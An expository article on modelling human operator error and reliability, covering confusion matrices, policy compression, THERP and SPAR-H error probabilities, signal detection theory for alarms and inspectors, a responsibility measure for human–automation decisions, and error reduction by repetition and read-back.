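|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 36% | 57% | 7% |
| C | 36% | 7% | 57% |

The operator is right 80% of the time and transmits 0.45 bits. When signal B appears, the operator wrongly answers A five times as often as C. Without the factor P*, the same β would give 80% correct responses to every signal, with errors split evenly. Overall accuracy would be the same, but the operator would have to transmit 0.56 bits. Favouring the common response therefore reduces the information needed for the same overall accuracy, but makes errors on rare signals more likely. This prediction is worrying for control rooms, where the rare signals tend to be the important ones.

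### What people did

Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In the first task, one picture appeared either as often as the others or three times as often. When it appeared more often, people who pressed a wrong key for another picture slightly preferred the frequent picture's key to the other wrong key, although both were equally likely to earn a reward. People also earned more on average than when all the pictures were equally frequent, with about the same T.

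In the second task, one key was correct for all three pictures, but two of the pictures also had another correct key. People favoured the shared key even where the other was just as good. In the third task, cutting the time limit from 2 seconds to 1 lowered both T and the reward. With less time, people made more errors towards the key that was most often correct, but not significantly more towards the less common key. Ordinary models of learning from reward did not predict that time pressure would bias errors in this way.

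The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Most people earned less than the best policy with the same T would have earned, so they also made errors that the formula does not explain. Several versions of the model fitted the data about equally well. People's values of T were moderately correlated across tasks, but Lai and Gershman could not tell whether this reflected a fixed capacity or how much effort each person chose to make.

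Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019) measured this shortfall in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Eleven people, including one of the researchers, judged the roundness of ellipses hidden among moving dots. They could choose among 12 narrow categories for 1 point, 6 wider ones for 0.8 points, or 3 very wide ones for 0.6 points. A wrong answer earned nothing. Somebody who can distinguish only 6 categories should therefore choose the wider category for a certain 0.8 points instead of guessing between two narrow ones for an average of 0.5.

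As the dots became harder to read, people chose wider categories, as the theory predicts. They achieved about 70% of the possible gain, which is the difference between the best payoff without any information and the best payoff with the T they transmitted. An operator who is unsure which valve has failed can likewise trade precision for a lower risk of error by reporting "a fault in the cooling system", but has to guess if the form accepts only the name of a valve.

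Liu and Gershman (2025) describe another limit in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*. When many actions are possible, people consider only some of them, and someone who considers N actions can transmit at most log₂ N bits. Liu and Gershman found that people adjusted both the number of actions they considered and the complexity of their policy, and stayed close to the optimum. But even with a clear display, an operator will not choose the right action without thinking of it.

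### Inferring what an error costs

In all these tests, researchers assume they know how much each error matters to the person. In 2016 the cognitive scientist Chris Sims examined a task in which people had to identify stimuli, first assuming that all errors mattered equally. By that standard, people used their information inefficiently. A more flexible weighting of errors fitted the data almost perfectly, but it had many adjustable values.

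In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), Sims extended the approach to nine published sets of data on confusions between stimuli, including tastes, colours, loudness and spoken consonants. He inferred the costs from each confusion matrix and then used them to reproduce the matrix closely. This is weak evidence that people minimise costs, because the costs were inferred from the same errors they are supposed to explain.

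An older loudness experiment allows a better test because the experimenter changed the payoffs. People lost points for errors, and in one condition they lost more for overestimating a tone than for underestimating it. The loss functions that Sims inferred were symmetrical when the penalties were equal and asymmetrical when they were not. People's errors therefore depend on the penalties, so a confusion matrix measured in a test that penalizes all errors equally may not hold in a plant where one of them causes an accident.

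Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to sequences of actions, so far only in computer simulations. Their simulated learner must reach a goal on a grid while avoiding holes or a cliff, and it receives a penalty for every bit of information it uses. A high penalty leads to simple habits and fast responses, except near the hazards, where the predicted response time stays long. When the hazards move, the performance of learners with simple habits drops less at first, but they never perform as well as the others. If human operators are similar, a sudden change in a plant would at first most affect those with the most finely tuned routines.

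### Human error probabilities

Engineers who assess the safety of weapons or nuclear plants seldom measure T. They use human reliability analysis, which gives each task a human error probability and combines these probabilities with those of equipment failures. Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, describes an early and influential version from Sandia Corporation, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The method is called THERP, for Technique for Human-Error Rate Prediction, and has five steps:

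1. Define the system failure to be evaluated.
2. List everything people do in the system, and how it relates to the system's tasks.
3. Predict an error rate for each of these operations.
4. Work out how the errors affect the system.
5. Recommend changes, and repeat the calculation until the failure rate is acceptable.

An error can be leaving out a step, doing it wrongly, out of order, or too late, or adding a step that does not belong. These count as errors only if they could make the system less likely to succeed.

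For the third step, Swain used measured error rates where suitable ones existed, and otherwise a set of tables from the American Institute for Research. The tables break an action down into what the person perceives, decides and does, and give each feature of the equipment a probability of not causing an error. For reading a label, three of the entries are:

| Feature of the label | Probability of no error |
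|---|---|
| Four or five digits | 0.9992 |
| Clear and concise | 0.9999 |
| Printing 1/8 inch high | 0.9994 |

The product is 0.9985, so the probability of an error in reading the label is 0.15%. Printing the label 1/5 inch high raises the last entry to 0.9997 and lowers the error probability to 0.12%. The analyst includes the figures for the decision and the response by multiplying them in the same way. If a procedure has ten steps that each fail independently 0.15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 1.5%.

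The values in the tables are nominal and assume reasonably well-designed equipment, adequate training and average motivation. Sandia's analysts adjusted them by rule of thumb. Badly designed equipment could multiply the error rate by ten or more, while poor training and motivation would usually multiply it by no more than five. A factor of five raises the label's error rate from 0.15% to 0.75%.

The tables' compilers also multiplied error rates from experiments by about 0.008 to correct for the difference between the laboratory and the field, so a 10% error rate in the laboratory becomes 0.08% on the job. Swain explains that experimenters often make tasks difficult on purpose, because frequent errors let them find differences with fewer participants. Operators in the field also have other tasks competing for their attention, and may face stress that no laboratory reproduces. A single correction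 factor for all tasks is crude, but error rates in the laboratory do differ from those in the field. Confusion matrices have the same problem, because most come from experiments designed to make participants confuse the stimuli.

Swain calls the prediction of human error an art as well as a science. The predictions of Sandia's two specialists differed by no more than about 30%, but this agreement does not show that they were accurate. Swain acknowledges that nobody had done nearly enough to validate predictions from the tables.

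Later methods kept the same structure. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* adapted it to power plants, and was also meant to help users recognise equipment and procedures that make errors more likely. Boring and Blackman describe a simpler method, SPAR-H, which starts with one nominal error rate for thinking tasks and another for actions. The analyst then multiplies the relevant rate by factors for eight conditions that affect performance. For each condition, the analyst typically chooses between nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance.

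### Estimates from plants and simulators

Sträter (2000), in *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience*, compared THERP with events in real plants. He analysed 165 events involving human error from a German database and derived predictions for 79 of THERP's items. Overall agreement was good, but some of the deviations were large enough to matter in a safety analysis.

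Simulators let researchers count the successes as well as the errors. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, used data from licensed crews in simulated digital control rooms. They examined 18 points in accident scenarios where a crew had to reach a correct decision in time. Between 3 and 14 crews faced each one. The researchers also used the results to update a THERP curve that gives the probability of a wrong diagnosis from the available time alone. These are five of the 18 cases:

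| Time available | Crews that erred | Estimate from these crews | Estimate from the updated curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1 of 14 | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| 25 minutes | 0 of 14 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 32 minutes | 0 of 10 | 6.7% | 0.07% |
| 32 minutes | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.07% |
| 100 minutes | 9 of 9 | 100% | 0.007% |

The estimate of 4.8% comes from 14 crews that made no errors. In such cases, the researchers chose the error probability at which an error-free record would have a 50% chance, which for 14 crews means solving (1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.5. The result depends entirely on the number of crews, and an estimate of 0.1% would require about 700 crews without an error.

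The two cases with 32 minutes show that available time alone explains little. The curve gives both the same error probability, yet no crew failed in one and seven out of ten failed in the other. The curve describes nominal conditions, so adjustment factors have to account for the difference. For example, Kim and colleagues estimated that when crews have 20 to 40 minutes, poor teamwork makes an error 3.2 times as likely as normal teamwork does. But even multiplying by all four factors they list for this range raises the estimate only from 0.07% to about 4.5%. Something about the situation that these factors do not capture probably misled the crews that failed.

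### One number or a whole table

A confusion matrix for four signals contains 12 independent numbers, because each of the four rows has to add up to 100%. A human error probability reduces them to one number and omits which wrong response the operator gives. The operator with the keys in the wrong order has an error probability of 100%. The matrix clearly shows that new labels would solve the problem, but the error probability does not.

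A single error probability also depends on what counts as an opportunity for error. The operator who never reports a fault has an error probability of 1% if every check counts, and 100% if only faults count. Analysts can recover some of the lost detail by giving each type of error its own probability, such as closing the wrong valve or closing no valve, and enough of these probabilities together make up a row of the matrix.

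In exchange, an error probability fits directly into the rest of a safety calculation. If a pump fails once in 1,000 starts, and the operator independently fails to start the backup 1 time in 100, both fail once in 100,000 starts. Bits can't be combined with a pump's failure rate in this way. Error probabilities also cover skipped steps and steps in the wrong order, which don't fit naturally into a matrix of signals and responses. They also need less data, which matters when errors are rare. An analyst judging whether a plant is safe enough will therefore usually prefer the error probability, while a designer deciding what to change learns more from the matrix.

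### Errors that are not noise

Both approaches treat an error as an event with a certain probability. Critics point out that many errors have reasons. The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips and lapses, in which people fail to do what they intended, from mistakes, in which they do what they intended but the intention was wrong. The engineer Jens Rasmussen saw many errors as a by-product of people experimenting and adapting at work, in conditions where a failed attempt happened to have bad consequences. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study people and machines as joint systems, add that observers usually call an action an error only after they know how it turned out.

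In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The control room indicator showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They were right if the signal is defined as the indicator, but wrong if it is defined as the valve's position, which nobody could have learned from that indicator alone. Counting this error as noise in the operator would put the fault in the wrong part of the system.

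Wrong intentions also produce a different pattern of errors. If an operator errs at random on 1% of steps, the chance of getting ten steps in a row wrong is 1 in 10²⁰. If the operator instead misdiagnoses the problem 1% of the time and then follows the wrong procedure faithfully, the chance is 1%. The second operator is far more dangerous, even though both have the same error rate per step.

A US panel that reviewed research on nuclear safety in the late 1980s made a related objection. In the National Academies' *Human Performance*, the panel called the error probabilities of the time "sophisticated guesses", because most came from expert judgement that nobody had checked against data. It also argued that even accurate averages don't show when an error is likely or how to prevent it. The panel wanted models of what causes errors, and it listed how far errors are chance events as an open question.

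Policy compression partly answers these critics because it explains why some errors are biased in a particular direction. Reason likewise observed that people who are unsure tend to fall back on what they do most often. But policy compression takes the set of signals and their rewards as given, so it cannot explain the errors of an operator who has misunderstood what the signals mean.

### A separate channel for each context

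A defender of the channel model can reply that the probabilities may depend on the context. The operator then has a confusion matrix p(y|x,c) for each context c, such as normal operation, a night shift or a misleading display, instead of a single matrix p(y|x).

Errors that look like noise in pooled data can be a regular response to a context that the analyst left out. Suppose two signals are equally likely and the operator always believes the display. The display is correct 90% of the time and reversed the other 10%, because of a wiring fault that appears in one operating mode. Pooled over both modes, the operator makes 10% errors and transmits 0.53 bits, the same as somebody who makes 10% errors at random. Within each mode, T is a full bit and the operator adds no noise. Repairing the wiring would remove every error, and telling the operator to be more careful would not help.

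This reply is sound, but it requires a lot of data. SPAR-H's eight conditions, at three levels each, produce 3⁸, or 6,561, contexts. A separate four-signal matrix for each context would require estimating 78,732 numbers. At 1,200 trials per matrix, as in the first worked example, that would take almost 8 million trials. SPAR-H avoids this by assuming that each condition multiplies the error probability by a fixed factor, regardless of the other conditions. This requires only the nominal rates and about 16 factors, but it cannot represent a condition that does harm only in combination with another.

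More data on human error are becoming available. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has searched the research literature for such data and assembled them in a collection called IDHEAS-DATA. Cooper, Lois and colleagues write that since the 1970s the field has moved towards studying the conditions that lead people to take unsafe actions.

Data on known contexts can't cover a context that nobody has thought of. The National Academies panel cites an analysis of about 30,000 events in nuclear plants, half of which involved a unique combination of systems, components and human failures. A matrix for such a combination would rest on a single observation, made after the event. If the context includes the operator's theory of what is going wrong, the analyst also has to find out what that theory is, because it isn't in the record of signals and responses.

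## Operators who act on an alarm or a recommendation

Many of the signals an operator receives come from other detectors, such as an alarm that sounds when a reading passes a threshold or an inspection system that marks parts as defective. These devices also make errors, so the operator has to decide how much weight to give their signals. Signal detection theory describes the operator and the device in the same terms. A newer measure, based on entropy, estimates how much of the resulting decision comes from the operator.

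### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory deals with decisions between two states of the world. One is the signal, such as a defective part, and the other is noise, meaning anything that could be mistaken for a signal. The detector, whether a person or a device, observes a value that tends to be higher for signals. In the basic version, the values for signals and for noise have Gaussian distributions of equal width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a d′ of zero cannot tell signals from noise.

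The distributions overlap, so the detector also needs a cutoff above which it responds "signal". The response criterion, β, fixes the cutoff as a likelihood ratio: at the cutoff, the observed value is β times as likely to come from a signal as from noise. When β is 1, the cutoff lies halfway between the means. Lowering β catches more signals but causes more false alarms:

| d′ | β | Signals detected | Noise that sets off a false alarm |
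|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 2.3 | 0.03 | 99.6% | 65% |

The detectors in the last two rows have the same sensitivity (d′), although one gives five times as many false alarms. An experimenter can calculate d′ by converting the hit and false-alarm percentages to standard deviations of a Gaussian distribution and subtracting the second from the first.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that this gives a common scale for a person, a machine and the two together. They also note that the standard theory sorts every state of the world into signal or noise. This division suits a valve that is open or shut better than a bearing slowly wearing out.

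### Two detectors in series

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an alarm and its operator as two detectors that watch partly correlated noisy channels. The alarm responds first, and the operator may then examine the data and confirm or overrule the alarm. By the data-processing inequality, an operator who knows only whether the alarm has sounded cannot transmit more information about the plant than the alarm does. The pair can therefore do better than the alarm only if the operator has evidence besides the alarm.

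An ideal operator adjusts the criterion to the alarm. If P is the probability of a signal and each V is the value of an outcome, the best criterion is

β = [(1 − P)/P] × [(V for correctly responding "noise" − V for a false alarm) / (V for a detected signal − V for a missed one)].

When the alarm sounds, P rises and β falls, so the operator should need less evidence to respond "signal". When it stays silent, the operator should need more.

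Suppose 40% of the parts on a production line are defective. The inspector gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for rejecting a good part and loses 2 for accepting a defective one. Without an alarm, the inspector's best β is 1.5 × 2/3, or 1. With an alarm that has a d′ of 2.3 and a β of 1, the probability of a defect is 82% when the alarm sounds and 9% when it does not. The inspector's best β is then 1/7 when the alarm sounds and 7 when it does not. If the inspector's own d′ is 1, the best cutoff is 1.9 standard deviations below the midpoint when the alarm sounds and 1.9 above it when the alarm is silent. With these cutoffs, the inspector should overrule the alarm on fewer than 2% of parts.

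Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and operator together. An example with 100 faults in 1,000 checks shows why. The operator looks at the data only when the alarm sounds. The alarm and the operator each have a d′ of 2.3, their evidence is independent, and all errors count equally.

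| | Strict alarm (β = 9) | Lenient alarm (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 74 | 200 |
| Errors if the operator obeys every alarm | 58 | 125 |
| Errors if the operator examines every alarm | 49 | 37 |
| Errors if the operator can examine only 74 alarms and ignores the rest | 49 | 77 |

The strict setting is best for the alarm alone. The lenient setting is better for the alarm and operator together if the operator has time for 200 alarms, because the operator can correct false alarms but not missed faults. If the operator has time for only 74, the lenient setting is worse. Sorkin and Woods likewise conclude that designers can gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

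### A measure of who decides

Sensitivity measures how good the joint decisions are, but not whether the person contributed to them. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure of the person's actual contribution to outcomes, which they call causal responsibility. The measure applies Shannon's entropy to a model of how information flows between the person and the machine. They distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, which refers to the duties for which the person is accountable.

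Let Y be the machine's output and X the action the person takes. The machine's output accounts for part of the entropy of the actions, H(X). The responsibility measure is the share it does not account for:

responsibility = H(X|Y)/H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)]/H(X).

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the action and the output. The second form holds because the joint entropy equals the entropy of the output plus the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, mistakenly print the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). That version would give a score of 2.1, when the maximum is 1, to somebody who ignores an alarm that sounds half the time and acts on 10% of occasions.

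Take an alarm that sounds on half of all checks, and an operator who does what it indicates 90% of the time, whether or not it sounds. The operator also acts on half the checks, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the alarm's output is known, the only uncertainty is whether the operator followed it, which is h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. The responsibility is therefore 0.47. Other rates of agreement give these values:

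| Share of checks on which the operator follows the alarm | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

The operator who scores 0.47 departed from the alarm in only 10% of cases, so the score is not the share of cases the operator decided. In the last row, an operator who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates changes every outcome but scores zero. The measure is undefined for an operator who always takes the same action, because H(X) is then zero.

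### Rectangles and a coloured light

Douer and Meyer combined the measure with signal detection theory to calculate what its value should be for a given person and device. They assumed that the person knows the device's sensitivity and criterion, has independent evidence, and combines the two sources in the best way. They then tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University.

The students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. The overlap was large for half of the students, giving them a d′ of 1, and small for the others, giving them a d′ of 2.3. The aid turned a small square red for items it classified as defective and green for items it classified as intact. The share of defects and the points were the same as in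 the production-line example above. Each student did 100 trials with a weak aid (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3). The researchers analysed the second 50 of each, which followed a practice block.

| Students' own d′ | Aid's d′ | Responsibility predicted | Responsibility measured | Best possible combined d′ | Combined d′ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
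| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

As predicted, responsibility was lower with the strong aid and higher for the better judges. The large discrepancy is in the second row, where weak judges with the strong aid had almost four times the predicted responsibility. As a result, their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. With balanced errors, an operator with a d′ of 2.0 earns about 31 points in 50 trials, and one who copies the light earns 35.

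The weak judges should have moved their cutoffs by 3.9 standard deviations between a red and a green light, but they moved them by only 2.0 on average. Someone who made this smaller shift with perfect consistency would have a responsibility of 47%, so the small shift alone is enough to explain the measured 46%.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the weak judges overestimated their own ability. The ratings offer some support for this, since the weak judges rated their ability 4.5 out of 7 and the good judges 5.3, a small gap for such a large difference in sensitivity. But people also shift their criterion too little in experiments without any aid, when only the frequency of signals changes. The students may therefore have judged their ability fairly well and still adjusted too cautiously. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, describes a general tendency to disregard imperfect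 aids even when their advice would help.

### An aid with different priorities

The designers of an alarm may fear a missed fault more than its users do, and so set a lower criterion. The theory predicts that an operator who is a poor judge should then take on much more responsibility, even though the device is just as sensitive as before.

An experiment with thirty other students tested this. The students all had a d′ of 1, and both aids had a d′ of 2.3. One aid used a β of 1, which matched the students' payoffs. The other used a β of 0.03, so it missed 0.4% of defects but showed red for 65% of intact items. Each student again did 100 trials with each aid.

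| | Matching aid (β = 1) | Cautious aid (β = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Items that are defective when the light is red | 82% | 51% |
| Items that are intact when the light is green | 91% | 99% |
| Responsibility predicted | 12% | 73% |
| Responsibility measured | 43% | 85% |
| Best possible combined d′ | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Combined d′ achieved | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The prediction held, and the excess responsibility with the matching aid appeared again. With the cautious aid, the students did no better than their unaided sensitivity of 1.0. The red light came on in about 80% of trials, so it gave them little information, and they responded to it almost correctly. The green light was right 99% of the time, so they should have accepted practically every item when it came on. Instead they kept judging the rectangles themselves, with a cutoff at which a person with a d′ of 1 would reject about 14% of the intact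 items.

The students rated the cautious aid's ability at 3.6 out of 7 and the matching aid's at 5.9. This difference is reasonable given how much information each aid transmits, although it looks like an error by d′, which is the same for both. The matching aid transmits 0.44 bits per item about whether the item is defective, and the cautious aid transmits 0.17 because it shows red so often.

Predicted and measured responsibility have a correlation of 0.98 across the six averages from both experiments, which Douer and Meyer present as evidence that the model describes real behaviour. The correlation shows that the averages lie near a straight line, but not that the predictions are right. Measured responsibility rises by only about 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point of predicted responsibility, and the line passes close to the two averages with the largest prediction errors.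 The model ranks combinations of person and aid well, but it is unreliable for predicting the amount of responsibility when the aid is much better than the person.

### Why a coin flip scores 1

An operator who ignores the alarm and decides by flipping a coin has a responsibility of 1, the highest possible score. The action doesn't depend on the alarm's output, so the formula attributes all of the variation in the action to the person, even though that variation is random noise.

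Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose the balanced alarm from the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and three operators each depart from it on 10% of checks:

| When the operator departs from the alarm | Responsibility | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it is wrong | 0.47 | 90% |
| At random | 0.47 | 74% |
| Only when it is right | 0.47 | 70% |

A record of the true state, S, would separate these operators. The numerator of the measure then splits into two parts:

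H(X|Y) = T(X;S|Y) + H(X|Y,S).

The first part is the information about the true state that the person's action adds to the alarm's. The second is variation that neither the alarm nor the true state explains. For the operator who departs from the alarm only when it is wrong, 0.27 of the 0.47 bits are added information and 0.20 are unexplained variation. For the operator who departs at random, all 0.47 bits are unexplained.

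Douer and Meyer rule out the coin flip by assumption. Their model has no internal noise to produce variation, and its application to alarms assumes a rational operator. A rational operator who cannot tell signals from noise would follow the alarm and score close to zero. In their theory, therefore, a person goes against the alarm only when their own evidence outweighs it.

This protection is partial, because a rational operator's evidence is noisy. For a weak judge who uses the strong aid perfectly, the 12% responsibility comes from 0.116 bits of variation, of which only 0.014 bits add information about the item. The rest comes from chance variation in how the item looks. The assumption also doesn't cover the responsibility Douer and Meyer measured in the experiments, which they computed from whatever the students did. When students gave the aid too little weight, higher scores went with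 worse decisions.

### Judging one past event

The measure averages over many decisions, but after an accident people usually want to know about a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. Entropy can't be estimated from a single event, so the paper replaces the measure with two others.

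One measure estimates the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability of a signal, one from the alarm alone, one from the person's own observation alone, and one from the best combination of the two. The person's share is larger when the combined estimate is further from the alarm's estimate, relative to its distance from the person's. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

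In their example, signals occur 20% of the time, the system has a d′ of 2.0 and the person has a d′ of 1.5. The system indicates a signal, which alone would make the probability 72%. The person observes a value that strongly suggests noise, which alone would make it 1%. Together they give 8%. This is 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the person's share is

0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%.

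The less sensitive detector contributed most of the information here, because its observation happened to be so clear.

The other measure rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. The best action scores 1, and any other action scores e^(−d), where d is the difference between its expected value and that of the best action. In the example, the expected value is 7.6 points for responding "noise" and −8.4 for responding "signal". "Noise" scores 1, even though it turned out to be wrong, and "signal" scores almost 0. This measure handles the coin flip because it gives a low rating to a random action that goes against strong evidence.

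However, the rating depends on the unit the analyst uses for the payoffs. If every payoff in the example were a tenth as large, the same decision to respond "signal" would score 0.20 instead of almost zero. An investigator also has to know what the person saw, but Douer and Meyer acknowledge that usually only the action is recorded.

### When the operator changes during the task

All of these calculations assume that the abilities of the person and the machine are known and constant. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) drops this assumption and models decisions in which the evidence changes over time. It replaces the ratio of entropies with a concept called causation strength.

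In Saad and Meyer's test case, a machine needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but even a very sensitive machine is unlikely to sway a person who is also highly sensitive. A change in the person's sensitivity, for example through fatigue, can shift this balance abruptly, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff". The static model also predicts a large effect. With the strong aid, a judge's predicted responsibility is 47% at a d′ of 2.3 and 12% at a d′ of 1. An inspector who tires during a shift could go from sharing the decision to approving what the machine indicates, even though their duties haven't changed.

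### A human in the loop

Rules for automated systems often require a person to take part in decisions. Douer and Meyer argue that this requirement guarantees very little. When the person and the machine have the same priorities, the person's responsibility depends mainly on the ratio of their sensitivities (d′). In an example where 20% of objects are targets, the person's responsibility falls below 20% once the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as large. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room fault in which the automated alert is so much more reliable than the operator that a rational operator should always obey it, which reduces the operator's causal responsibility to zero.

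Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that detects and classifies possible targets. They cite a US policy that such systems must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a British policy that weapons will always be under human control. An operator can satisfy such a rule by sitting in a closed room and pressing a button whenever a light comes on. This operator authorises every attack but has no information except the light, so the machine's output determines every action.

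The model treats a weapon that fires only if the operator approves (in the loop) the same as one that fires unless the operator objects (on the loop), because the same information passes between the person and the machine. The two are equivalent only because the model ignores time. If an operator needs ten seconds to judge a target but has five, the in-the-loop weapon does not fire and the on-the-loop weapon does.

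Douer and Meyer also warn that operators who contribute little may still take the blame when the machine fails. Those who sense how little they contribute may lose motivation, or interfere more than they should. Designers can give such operators duties in which they have independent information, accept a machine that works without them, or limit the machine and lose some of its performance. Douer and Meyer leave that choice to designers and regulators.

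Douer and Meyer's argument is strong where the operator has no separate evidence, but a low responsibility score does not by itself make the person unimportant. Suppose a system marks 500 of 1,000 objects as targets, and the operator vetoes attacks on 10 of them because they are civilian vehicles. The operator's responsibility is only 7%, and it would be the same if the operator had picked the 10 at random. The formula gives no extra weight to errors that cost lives. Designers also often keep a person in the loop for unexpected events, but the formula averages over ordinary operation, so these events contribute almost nothing to the score. Douer and Meyer reply that people may be unable to cope with such events either, and the score cannot show whether they can.

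## Reducing errors by repetition, read-back and feedback

Shannon's coding theorem shows that a suitable code can make transmission almost error-free at any rate below capacity. An operator who answers 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, at random, has a capacity of 0.53 bits per answer, so an ideal code would need only about 1.9 answers for each bit. But in such a code each answer depends on a long block of the message, often thousands of bits, and nobody can work out such answers in their head while watching a plant. The procedure or the machine has to do the coding, so that the operator has to answer only questions a person can manage.

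### Asking again

The simplest code is repetition. Suppose three people answer the same question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three people answer independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Five people bring it down to 0.9% and seven to 0.3%. Seven answers per bit still leave more errors than an ideal code could with 1.9. Repetition can make the error rate as low as desired, but the number of answers needed per bit grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

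The first two people agree 82% of the time, and then a third cannot change the majority. A supervisor who asks a third person only when the first two disagree needs 2.18 answers on average and gets the same 2.8% error rate. It is also useful to record whether the vote was unanimous, because a unanimous answer from three people is wrong 0.14% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as one person alone.

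### When checkers share a mistake

These figures assume that people err independently. Suppose that half of each person's errors come from a misleading label on the gauge panel. On 5% of questions, the label misleads everyone. On the rest, each person errs independently 5.3% of the time, so the individual error rate is still 10%. The majority is now wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more people cannot bring that below 5%.

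THERP, the method for predicting human error probabilities, allows for this with five levels of dependence between one task and the next. The 1980 draft of its handbook, which the NRC published, raises the probability of a second failure when the first has already happened. For two checkers who each miss 1% of faults, the rounded values are:

| Dependence | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Faults that both miss |
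|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 5% | 0.05% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 1% |

An independent second check reduces missed faults by a factor of one hundred. If the second check is moderately dependent on the first, the factor is about seven, and if it is highly dependent, the factor is only two.

The percentages come from judgement. An earlier version used 25%, 50% and 75% for the three middle levels, but the handbook replaced these values because the jump from zero to low dependence seemed too large. The handbook calls the new values interim and tells analysts to prefer real data when they have it. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels do not cover the possible range of dependence consistently.

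The handbook illustrates the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way has high dependence between the two attempts. Adding from the bottom up the second time lowers the dependence, though they may still misread the same 3 as an 8 both times. If they wait a day, the two additions are practically independent. But someone who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction will probably misunderstand it again the next day, so the dependence stays high or complete for errors of interpretation.

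In another example, a technician calibrates three instruments. If each calibration fails independently 1% of the time, all three fail once in a million. But a mistake in setting up the test equipment can spoil all three. The handbook assumes that the technician makes this mistake 1% of the time, adjusts the first instrument without suspicion, and in 90% of cases checks the equipment when the second one also needs adjusting. All three calibrations then fail once in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as if the failures were independent.

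Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence between larger failures to a wrong understanding that persists. By their account, a mistaken diagnosis makes the next error more likely, but a slip by somebody who understands the situation does not. New information, such as an alarm or a question from a colleague, ends the dependence if it changes the operator's mind, but has no effect if the operator explains it away. Even a short break is sometimes enough, though a new crew or a long interval does not guarantee independence.

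Adding people to a control room may therefore do little to catch errors. In a worked analysis from 1983, the NRC expected several people to be present during an accident but gave credit for only three, because staff tend to follow the shift supervisor's line of thought. A majority vote among such a crew could simply reflect the supervisor's opinion.

### Reading an instruction back

Pilots and air traffic controllers use a different check, called read-back:

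1. The controller gives an instruction, such as a new heading.
2. The pilot repeats it, along with the aircraft's call sign.
3. The controller compares the repetition with the instruction.
4. If they differ, the controller corrects the pilot, who reads back the correction.

The controller acts much like the observer in Shannon's thought experiment, who sees both ends of a channel and sends corrections. Unlike that observer, who never makes a mistake, the controller can err and has to listen while doing other work. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* notes that US rules require controllers to make sure read-backs are correct, while pilots have only guidance that they "should" read back altitudes, headings and runways.

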